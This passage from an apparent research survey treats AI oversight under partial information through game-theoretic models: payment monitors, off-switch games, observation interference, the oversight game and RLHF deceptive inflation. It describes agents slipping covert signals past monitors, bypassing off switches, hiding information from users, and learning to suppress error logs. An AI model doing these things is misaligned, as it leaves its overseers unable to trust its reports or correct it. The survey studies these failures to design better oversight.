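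Suppose the payments assistant attaches a note to each transfer stating where the instruction came from, and it has just obeyed a planted instruction. It can write "external, genuine" without contradicting the log, because the log records both genuine and planted instructions as "external". If it wrote "internal", the note would conflict with the log. If the monitor also sees the suppliers' confirmations, it can detect the false claim that the instruction was genuine. So the note is unreliable on exactly the distinction that the monitor has no other way to check.

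The bound fails if the monitor does not cross-check, since a note that reads "internal" would then pass even though the log records "external". It can also fail if the agent's actions affect the other channels. For example, an assistant that can write to the confirmation system could confirm the account itself. Mahran therefore recommends adding channels that the agent cannot influence, such as a log it cannot write to, rather than analysing the controlled channel more closely. If a second monitor colludes with the agent, the operator has in effect lost a channel.

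An agent can also use a channel it controls to pass messages to an outsider. For example, the assistant could write "paid" or "settled" in the payment reference as a signal. A monitor that treats the two words alike cannot detect the signal. Mahran proves that a monitor that distinguishes them but looks at one output at a time can detect the signal only if the signal changes how often each word appears. If both words are equally common, swapping them goes unnoticed until their normal frequencies change.

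### Sensors that an opponent can block

A monitor that inspects only when its support is mixed is choosing what to observe during the game. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) analyses such games when the opponent can interfere with the sensors. In each round, player 1 chooses an action and a set of sensors to query. Each sensor reports whether the current state belongs to a fixed group of states. Player 2 sees the true state and can jam some sensors, which then return no reading. Player 1 updates her belief support as usual, using only the readings that arrive.

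In one of their examples, a move can lead to state 0, 1 or 2. States 1 and 2 require different actions, and the wrong one can lose the game for good. Three sensors are available:

| Sensor | Reports "yes" in states |
|---|---|
| Red | 0 and 1 |
| Blue | 1 and 2 |
| Green | 0 and 2 |

If the sensors always work, querying red and blue identifies the state. But if player 2 jams red, a "yes" from blue leaves the support {1, 2}, in which no action is safe. Querying red and green is better because if either fails, the other still separates state 1 from state 2. A player who assumes her sensors are reliable has no reason to prefer this pair.

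Treating failures as random accidents can also be a mistake. Player 1 may then believe she will reach her goal with probability 1, because a sensor that fails at random will eventually work. In another example, player 2, the attacker, keeps jamming the same sensor and player 1 never reaches the goal. Kulkarni and colleagues show how to calculate the states in which player 1 expects to win almost surely but the attacker wins instead. They suggest comparing the pattern of sensor failures with the one an attacker would choose.

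In the payments game, the monitor might use a program to look up each instruction's source. If a lookup fails, the support is still {G′, P′}, so a sound monitor blocks the transfer. An outsider who could make every lookup fail, perhaps by overloading the program, would bring back the 38 false blocks but could not steal anything. If the operator assumed failures were accidental and let transfers through after three failed lookups, the outsider could steal money.

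False readings are more dangerous than missing ones. If the lookup returns "genuine" for a planted instruction, the monitor no longer considers the true state possible and allows the theft. The model needs a transition for false readings unless the operator can rule them out.

### Random inspection as deterrence

Inspecting a random half of the external transfers and allowing the rest lets half of the planted ones through. Random inspection might still work if it made people stop trying. The inspection game describes when it should. In the version set out by Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, a violator gains *g* and pays a penalty *p* if inspected, where *p* is larger than *g*. Someone who does not violate gets nothing. If the inspector checks with probability *y*, the expected payoff from a violation is

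*y*(*g* − *p*) + (1 − *y*)*g* = *g* − *yp*.

A violation is therefore unprofitable when *y* is greater than *g*/*p*. Suppose a dishonest supplier could gain 10,000 dollars from a false payment instruction. If caught, it would lose that money and another 40,000 dollars in business, so *p* is 50,000. Any inspection rate above 20% makes the attempt unprofitable. For 40 external transfers, that means just over 8 inspections on average instead of all 40.

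The required rate depends on the details:

- **Inspections that miss violations.** *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) considers inspections that catch a violation only with probability λ. The threshold then becomes *g*/(λ*p*). If a clerk catches half the false instructions she inspects, the company has to inspect more than 40% of transfers. If she catches fewer than 20%, even inspecting everything is not enough.
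- **Larger payments.** With *p* fixed at 50,000 dollars, a false payment of 40,000 dollars requires a rate above 80%. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the penalty instead grows with the gain. If a caught violator ends up losing *b* times the possible gain, the threshold is 1/(1 + *b*) for every amount.
- **A fixed number of inspections.** *Recursive Inspection Games* also covers an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. A violator who can tell that none are left has nothing to fear, so the company should not let outsiders learn when its inspections run out.

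The inspector's own incentives can undermine deterrence. Suppose each inspection costs *k* and each caught violation earns the inspector a reward *r*. If violations occur with probability *x*, an inspection is worth *xr* − *k* on average, so the inspector stops checking when *x* falls below *k*/*r*. Violations then become profitable again. In equilibrium the violation rate is *k*/*r*, and a higher penalty reduces only the inspection rate. A company can avoid this by programming the monitor to inspect at a fixed rate above *g*/*p*, even when inspections find nothing.

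The equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players. Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulate finite populations in which people copy others who did better. In these simulations, high penalties did suppress crime, but so did penalties only slightly above the gain, and the risk was greatest for penalties in between.

Random inspection deters only people who weigh the possible gain against the penalty. A language model that follows a planted instruction does not do this, and neither does an agent that misreads its task. The outsider who planted the instruction may, but often has little to lose. If an attempt costs 5 dollars of effort, could bring in 10,000 dollars and carries no other penalty, the company would have to inspect more than 99.95% of transfers to make such attempts unprofitable. Random inspection is better at deterring suppliers and employees, whom the company can identify and penalise.

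Even then, the guarantee is weaker than soundness. At an inspection rate just above 20%, a supplier who misjudges the risk and tries anyway succeeds almost 80% of the time. A sound monitor has to stop that supplier too, so it must inspect or block all 40 external transfers.

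## Relying on the agent to report or defer

So far, this report has treated the agent as part of player 2, an opponent who may do anything the model allows. But the payments assistant has read the invoice, so it may know that an outsider planted the instruction. If its goals match the company's, it could tell the monitor what it saw, or hold the transfer until someone approves it. Researchers study this possibility with games in which a human and an agent share one payoff and each may know something the other does not.

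### The off-switch game with private information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In this game, an agent can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human who may switch it off. The agent is unsure what the human wants, and the human knows everything the agent knows. If the human is rational, the agent does best by waiting, because she will stop the action exactly when it is harmful.

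Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows. Their game has one round:

1. Chance picks a state, and the human and the agent each receive a private observation.
2. The agent acts without asking, switches itself off, or waits.
3. If the agent waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the agent off.
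4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

If the agent acts without asking, it in effect disables the off switch. Waiting does not itself reduce the payoff, and both players know the rules and the probabilities. A policy specifies what a player does after each possible observation, and Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

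In their main example, a user asks an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's version | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
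| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1.

Suppose the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The average payoff with legacy code is then (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With modern code, the user still refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and agrees on version 2.0, so the average is 5/2 = 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, which is higher than for any other pair of policies. The agent has the same goal as the user, but it bypasses the off switch half the time because a user on version 1.0 would refuse legacy code that works.

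### When one side can make the whole decision

A player's observation is redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the other player's observation gives. Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies has the agent always wait if its own observation is redundant, and that some optimal pair has it never wait if the human's is. The better-informed player can therefore decide alone, even without knowing the whole state.

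In the payments game, the log shows only whether an item is internal or external, which the assistant also knows. If the assistant can also recognise planted instructions, the monitor has no information that the assistant lacks. An assistant with the company's goals would then do best to carry out genuine transfers and drop planted ones without consulting anyone, with no misses or false blocks. But this arrangement is also the one in which an assistant with other goals could do the most harm.

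A complete report also lets the side that receives it decide alone. If the agent can tell the user which code it has, it can always wait for the user to decide, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This works whenever one side has a separate message for each thing it might observe.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In another version of the example, the user may have version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Type A code is worth 1, −2 and 3 on these versions, and type B code is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the agent always asks before running the code, she agrees only on 2.0, and the average value is 1. If she sees the full number, the agent does best to run type A code without asking and to ask only about type B. When it asks, she can infer that the code is type B, but only because the agent doesn't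 ask about type A. She then allows the code on 1.1 and 2.0, and the average value is 4/3.

Giving the agent less information can backfire too. One bug-fixing assistant waits for approval when the code has few or some bugs, but not when it has many. If it can no longer distinguish "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

Limited communication can have the same effect. In the next table, the agent sees *a*, *b* or *c*, the user sees a number from 1 to 4, and all 12 combinations are equally likely. Each entry is the payoff if the action goes ahead.

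| User sees | Agent sees *a* | Agent sees *b* | Agent sees *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

- **No messages.** The agent always waits, and the user agrees only when she sees 4. The average is 30/12 = 2.5.
- **Two messages.** The agent uses them to distinguish *a* from *b*, and acts without asking when it sees *c*. The average is 39.5/12, or about 3.29. If it waited at *c* as well, it would have to reuse a message, and the average would be 3.25.
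- **Three messages.** The agent reports everything and always waits. The average is 41.5/12, or about 3.46.

The table adapts an example by Garber and colleagues. Their example, scaled to match the table, has +1 in place of +1.5. With +1, an agent with two messages does equally well by always waiting, a policy they overlook in their proof. Using +1.5 breaks the tie and restores their conclusion. If *a* and *b* are rare and their payoffs correspondingly large, an agent with two messages almost never waits.

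These examples assume that the human draws the right conclusion from being asked. If she ignores what the question implies, the effects of giving either side more or less information persist, and giving her more information can even lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Why a helpful agent may hide information

A helpful agent may also reduce what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games that can last many rounds. The human and the agent share a reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, and each sees only part of the state.

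An action interferes with observation if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first, by removing detail or adding noise, but not the first from the second.

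Often a helpful agent has reason to reveal information. Suppose it installs some software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. An experiment is then worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it. If the agent turns logging on, she runs it only after a success, and the average is +0.5. (Training on partial feedback can instead reward an agent for hiding the error.) Emmons and colleagues prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere. They find three reasons why other helpful agents might:

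- **To pass on what it knows.** A human wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the agent knows which are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, it does best to remove the incompatible versions from the list she sees.
- **To learn what she wants.** The human chooses between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The agent makes one look as if it were built for graphics, and her choice shows which kind to book for her later.
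- **To prevent mistakes.** The human must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better.

The last case assumes that the human sometimes errs, picking each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to its expected payoff. With the summary, she compares 4 with 0 and earns about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares 7 with 0 half the time and rarely errs. The other half of the time, she compares 1 with 0 and picks the worse setting in 27% of those cases. Her average is about 3.86, so the agent does slightly better by showing her the summary. This is true even though neither side has private information. The result about agents without private information does not apply here because it assumes a human who plays optimally.

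The human's inferences depend on whether she knows the agent's policy. If she knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids this kind of interference. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the state. The agent also has no need to hide items from a list if it has a free and unlimited channel to the human. In practice, though, reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them.

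Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulation, with 30,000 trials for each setting. Each of five products has two scores between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first score of every product, and the agent sees the second score of some. The agent hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest by their first scores, with some error.

When the human chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her, even though it knew only two of the second scores. When she chose more reliably, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. An agent with no private scores did worse with each additional product it hid, and an agent with more private scores had reason to hide more. These results come from one artificial game with no human subjects.

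A monitor therefore can't treat hiding as clear evidence of either help or harm. An assistant might remove an account from a clerk's list because it belongs to a thief, or remove the genuine account so that she picks the thief's. If the clerk sees only the shortened list, she can't tell which happened.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

*The Oversight Game* adds a control layer to an already trained agent. At each step, the agent chooses either to play, carrying out its intended action, or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses to trust or to oversee. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so she cannot stop an agent that plays.

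The main guarantee applies when each side's expected total reward *V* splits into two parts:

*V*(agent) = Φ + *U*(agent) and *V*(human) = Φ + *U*(human).

Both sides share Φ, the potential, and neither side's choices affect its own *U* term, *U*(agent) or *U*(human). The guarantee also needs the "ask-burden" assumption that *U*(human) does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. If such a switch in one state raises the agent's total, Φ must have risen, because *U*(agent) is unchanged. *U*(human) has not fallen, so the human's total rises too. An agent that gains by acting more independently therefore cannot make the human worse off.

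A simple way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward. In the experiments this includes a penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. In a gridworld test the penalty was 50 and each cost was 0.1. Ignoring later steps, the shared reward where the agent is about to do something unsafe is:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
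| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the human trusts, switching from asking to playing raises both sides' reward by 0.1, as the guarantee allows, but the unsafe action still goes ahead. Neither side can improve on "play, trust" by changing its choice alone, and both would have to change together to reach "ask, oversee". Overman and Bayati, who devised the game, prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair has the lowest oversight cost, and neither side can reduce that cost alone while staying safe. The proof does not ensure that two learners will find that pair.

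They did find a safe pair in the experiments. In the gridworld, the agent had learned its route before the researchers put lava on it, and its policy stayed fixed. The simulated human could recognise danger but not the best way around it, so her corrections were random safe moves. Within 2,500 rounds of training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the rates at which the agent asked and the human oversaw fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

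A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as e-mail and payment services. Two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, learned to play the agent and the human. On average, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw in 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. Both models received a description of the situation, and the reward depended on whether it was risky. The results therefore show that two models can learn to coordinate on risks they can both recognise. The experiment involved no real people and did not test a payments monitor that cannot tell G′ from P′.

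### What the human learns when the agent asks

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, keeps the same four choices and the shared reward but gives each side private information. Only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the agent knows how good its proposed action is.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The shelf is damaged 30% of the time, and only the robot can detect this. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, overseeing subtracts nothing, and stopping the robot is worth 0.

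Suppose the operator treats a question from the robot as routine. She expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it if the robot asked. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking about a damaged shelf, so it makes the grab and the stack falls.

Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. A question then tells the operator that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot is unsure how she values the outcomes, and gives a 50% chance that she is someone who would want the grab even from a damaged shelf. The average gain over never asking is still

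0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

An operator who ignores what the robot's question implies oversees only if the chance of damage is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. This threshold disappears if the questions are credible. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the operator would stop a harmful grab exceeds 100/840, or about 12%, however rare damage is. When the chance of damage is below 34%, the harm comes from the operator's failure to use what the robot knows.

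The robot's question is informative only because the robot does not ask when the shelf is sound. If it asked every time, the chance of damage after a question would be 30% again, and the operator would allow the grab. Permission prompts that users almost always approve, as in Claude Code, may carry little information for the same reason.

If the same kind of grab recurs, the operator can also learn from the results. A grab from a damaged shelf visibly fails 90% of the time, so she would discover the problem after about 1.1 such grabs on average, usually by seeing the stack fall. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will trust it this time, so that she knows about the damage in the next round. If the next round counts 90% as much as the current one, always asking about damage is better than never asking when there is more than about a 13% chance that she would stop the grab. Tong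 does not work out how best to combine the two kinds of learning.

### What the results assume

The four games make different assumptions about information but similar ones about goals.

| Game | Private information | Payoffs | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garber and colleagues | on both sides | shared | rational, or ignores what a question implies |
| Emmons and colleagues | on both sides | shared | rational, naive or prone to error |
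| *The Oversight Game* | none | shared, or linked by a potential | learns from rewards |
| Tong | on both sides | shared | rational, or ignores what a question implies |

The agent's optimal policies also depend on a correct model. For example, an agent that overestimates how often legacy code works may skip the off switch when it should wait. *The Oversight Game* requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe in each state. For payments, the people training the agent would need to know which transfers were planted, even if the monitor does not.

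A shared payoff may also leave out part of what the human wants. Garber and colleagues warn that an agent could then avoid shutdown in ways that maximise the payoff but that the human would reject.

### When the agent's goals differ

In the file-deletion example, the benefit of letting the agent skip the off switch depends on whether it shares the user's goals. Suppose the agent instead earns a reward every time it runs code. It then runs everything without asking, and the user's average payoff is (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 0.5. If she can force it to wait every time, she gets 1. Letting it skip the off switch therefore raises her payoff by 0.75 if it shares her goals and lowers it by 0.5 if it does not, so it is worthwhile if she is more than 40% sure that the goals match. If the payoff from a crash were −500 instead of −5, she would have to be more than 99.4% sure.

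Some guarantees weaken gradually as goals diverge. In *The Oversight Game*, suppose each side's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the human loses at most

4κ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action. Small differences per step can therefore make the guarantee weak over a long run, although two learners with slightly different costs still reached zero violations in the gridworld.

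An agent's preferences about being switched off can completely undermine deference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when someone does.

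*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference into the agent's goals. It defines a small set of utility functions, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options, and proves that they are enough to make the agent defer in an adapted one-round off-switch game. An operator would still have to establish that a trained model has these goals, and passing tests cannot prove that it does.

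Two results hold even if the human and the agent have different goals. If the human knows everything the agent knows and the agent cannot bypass her, she can make the decision herself. If she knows the agent's policy, she can infer information from its actions, even if the policy includes lying. But a payments operator usually has neither the assistant's information nor a complete account of its behaviour.

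Without such knowledge, the agent's report alone cannot shrink a belief support. Suppose the assistant labels every proposed transfer "genuine" or "planted". A label rules out a state only if the assistant could not have written that label in that state. If the assistant can write either label in both G′ and P′, the support stays {G′, P′} and the 38 false blocks remain.

The operator could remove them by deleting from the model every transition in which the assistant labels a planted transfer "genuine". The proof of soundness would then depend on the assistant never mislabeling a planted transfer. But an outsider who can plant a payment instruction can also plant an instruction to label the transfer "genuine". To rule out P′ without trusting the assistant, the monitor has to check the label against a channel that the assistant doesn't control.

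Reports can still change probabilities. If the assistant labels half of all planted transfers correctly and never mislabels a genuine one, an external transfer labelled "genuine" has about a 2.6% chance of being planted, compared with 5% without the label. This estimate fails if outsiders find a way to influence the labels.

The label "planted" can also be useful without a probability. Where blocking is harmless, a sound monitor stays sound if it blocks more transfers, so it can safely block any transfer the assistant labels "planted". This could catch an instruction that a colleague pasted into an internal ticket, a case the original nine-state model leaves out. If the label is wrong, the company delays a genuine payment but loses no money to a thief. The monitor should never release a transfer it would otherwise block just because the assistant labels it "genuine".

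## Training an agent whose evaluator sees only part

A company could also train its payments assistant to ignore planted instructions. An evaluator (a person or a program) scores the assistant's actions, and training adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores. If the evaluator sees as little as the monitor does, these scores can reward the wrong behaviour.

### When a more capable evaluator misjudges the work

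Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, explains that the problem can persist even if the evaluator is more capable than the agent. Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, then hands in only some of the numbers. The evaluator wants numbers that belong to a complete solution. She can solve the puzzle herself, but most of the solutions she finds won't match the agent's numbers, so she can't tell whether those numbers are part of any solution. The agent knows that they are because it started from a complete solution.

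A comment on the entry notes that the agent could justify its answer by revealing the rest of the solution. Other properties have no short proof. In another example from the entry, the evaluator wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An agent that hid a message could reveal it, but an agent that hid nothing has no quick way to show this. The evaluator has to give all the pictures the same score, so she either rewards hidden messages or fails to reward their absence. Similarly, a payments assistant can point to a planted line in an invoice, but it can't prove from the invoice alone that an instruction is genuine.

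One option in the entry is to show the evaluator the agent's thinking as well as its work. She would then have the same information as the agent, but she would need to understand how the agent thinks.

### What training on partial observations rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. A person compares pairs of runs, a program infers from her choices how much she values each run, and the agent learns to produce runs with high inferred values. Let *G*(*s*) be the true return of run *s*, meaning its total value to her. If she sees everything, the model assumes that she prefers *s* to *s*′ with probability

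σ(β(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

and β measures how reliably she picks the better run. With enough comparisons, the program can work out the difference in return between any two runs. If β = 1, for example, a 73% preference means a difference of 1.

If she sees only an observation *o* of each run, she forms a belief *B* about what happened, which may be wrong, and judges the run by its average return under that belief. The program then infers the apparent return

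*A*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) *G*(*s*′),

where the sum covers all runs *s*′. Training therefore produces the policy with the highest average apparent return.

For a policy π, let *G*(π) and *A*(π) be the average true and apparent returns. Let *O*(π) be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a run, counting zero for runs she doesn't overestimate, and let *U*(π) be the same for underestimates. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

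- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher *O* and a higher *A*. It looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower *U* and a lower *G*. It gives up real value while reducing how much the evaluator underestimates it.

They prove that if a policy is best for apparent return but not for true return, it must show at least one of these failures compared with any policy that is best for true return but not for apparent return. The theorem assumes that each run always gives the same observation. The reason is that

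*A*(π) = *G*(π) + *O*(π) − *U*(π).

The first policy has a higher *A* and a lower *G*, so its *O* − *U* must be higher. Either its *O* is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its *U* is lower, which is overjustification.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages during the CUDA installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user values a hidden failure at 1 less than a visible one.

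If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. In the first case below, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the user thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely when she sees such a log. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time, and she thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

| After the drivers, the agent | True return, case 1 | Apparent return, case 1 | True return, case 2 | Apparent return, case 2 |
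|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, a visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure has a true return of −5, but the user thinks the agent may have stopped, which has a return of 1, and averages the two to get (−5 + 1)/2 = −2. Hiding errors therefore has the highest apparent return, and the agent learns to do it, which is called deceptive inflation. The second case leads to overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the user would then probably suspect a hidden failure, so the agent instead learns to attempt an installation that usually fails, with the errors showing.

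More suspicion helps only in the first case, where the agent learns to show errors if the user's suspicion is above 5/6. When the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent doesn't learn to stop at any level of suspicion. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success earns credit. In simulated training with a 50% success rate, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicts.

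Deceptive inflation can occur without any intention to deceive. Suppose a clerk rates the payments assistant from the log, and a genuine payment is worth 1, a theft −10 and no payment 0. She believes 5% of transfers after external items are planted, so she values each one at 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The table compares two assistants on the 40 external items.

| Assistant | True return | Apparent return |
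|---|---|---|
| pays all 40 | 38 − 20 = 18 | 40 × 0.45 = 18 |
| pays only the 38 genuine ones | 38 | 38 × 0.45 = 17.1 |

Training favours the assistant that pays everything, because the clerk gives it credit for the two thefts. This meets the definition of deceptive inflation, although the assistant hides nothing. If a theft cost more than 19 times what a genuine payment is worth, the assistant would instead learn to pay nothing after external items. It does not learn to act on what it has read in either case.

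The clerk's 5% estimate is correct for the assistant that pays everything but too pessimistic for the careful one. If she knew that the careful assistant never makes payments requested by planted instructions, she would value its work at 38. Lang and colleagues show that true and apparent returns always agree on average if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic.

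### Inferring the true return from the evaluator's beliefs

If the training program knows what the evaluator believes after each observation, it can try to work back from her feedback to the true return. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the return up to a constant and a set of possible changes that they call the ambiguity. A change to the return function belongs to this set if it meets two conditions:

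- Some assignment of rewards to individual states would produce it.
- Its average is zero under the evaluator's belief after every observation.

Adding such a change leaves all her feedback the same, so no amount of feedback can rule it out.

In the payments example, the clerk's feedback shows that a transfer after an external item looks 0.45 better to her than no payment. If *g* is the value of a genuine payment and *t* the value of a theft, then

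0.95*g* + 0.05*t* = 0.45.

The true values, *g* = 1 and *t* = −10, satisfy this equation. But so do *g* = 0 and *t* = 9, and an assistant trained on the second pair would seek out thefts. The clerk's feedback on internal items removes the ambiguity. She knows those payments are genuine, and they lead to the same state D as genuine payments after external items, so her feedback on them shows that *g* = 1. The program can then calculate that *t* = −10. To train on these values, it also has to know which transfers are planted, for instance because the company planted them itself.

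The calculation depends on knowing the clerk's beliefs. If she thinks 4% of the transfers are planted but the program assumes 5%, it infers *t* = −7.8. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

The CUDA example remains ambiguous because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The feedback therefore shows only the average value of the two cases. The program could infer a very high value for success with errors hidden, offset by a lower value for ordinary success. It would then train the agent to hide errors.

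Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with training that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs. They tested both in four settings with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong policy in all four. The other method produced the right policy in all but the first CUDA case, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of its three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

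*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes evaluators' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, because real evaluators don't assign probabilities to entire runs. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A program that accounted for this mistake could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

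In this model, the true return of a run is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by the value the evaluator puts on that feature. Her rating is the same sum, using the strengths she believes are present. The program can infer the true return if the true feature strengths of every possible run can be formed by adding and subtracting multiples of the strengths she believes are present in the runs she rates.

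One example concerns code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings can't be used to infer how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards them would fit her ratings.

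She can solve the problem by rating a fifth piece in which she does notice a vulnerability. Suppose she rates it −3, and it otherwise looks the same to her as the piece with the missed vulnerability, which she rated 2. A vulnerability then lowers her rating by 5, so the program can correct the earlier rating from 2 to −3, even though she still hasn't noticed her mistake. To do this, the program must have information that she missed the first vulnerability and saw the second.

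Lang and Forré relax this requirement by letting the program use a different belief model, as long as that model can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the correct model can. If the substitute model leaves no ambiguity, the program infers the correct return without knowing which features the evaluator uses. But a more flexible model may leave more ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, a proposal they describe as preliminary.

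### A game between agent, monitor and verifier

Instead of modelling the evaluator's beliefs, a company can add a second reader to the training process. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, do this with a game that has two players and a fixed verifier:

1. The agent completes a task, and an evaluator who sees only part of the run gives it a reward.
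2. The monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none.
3. The verifier checks the monitor's statement and gives it a score *V*.

The monitor's payoff is *V*, and the agent's payoff is its reward minus λ*V*, where λ sets the size of the penalty. A perfect verifier gives *c* for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no deception, and −*c* for a false accusation or a missed deception.

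In what Li and colleagues call a subgame-perfect oversight equilibrium, the monitor makes the highest-scoring statement for every possible record, including those the agent never produces, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. Every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium, which can be found by working out the monitor's best statement for each record and then choosing the agent's best policy given the resulting penalties.

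An equilibrium is honest if the agent doesn't deceive and the monitor always judges correctly. Let Δ(π) = *A*(π) − *G*(π) be the amount by which the evaluator overrates policy π on average, and let *q*(π) be the probability that π produces a deceptive record. Li and colleagues assume that some honest policy π\* achieves the highest true return. With a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is honest if every dishonest policy π satisfies

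λ*c* *q*(π) > Δ(π) − Δ(π\*).

The expected penalty for deception must therefore exceed what the agent gains from being overrated. In the first CUDA case, the evaluator overrates hiding errors by 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and doesn't overrate showing them. If only hidden failures count as deception, *q* is 0.5, so λ*c* must be above 3 to meet the condition. A λ*c* above 2 would be enough to make hiding errors unprofitable, because hiding also lowers the true return and the condition doesn't include this loss.

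The penalty removes deceptive inflation but not overjustification, so an honest equilibrium can still be a bad one. In the second CUDA case, an agent that attempts a hopeless installation and leaves the errors visible deceives nobody, so the monitor has nothing to report. The agent still chooses the installation because installing has an apparent return of −2.5, compared with −4.4 for stopping.

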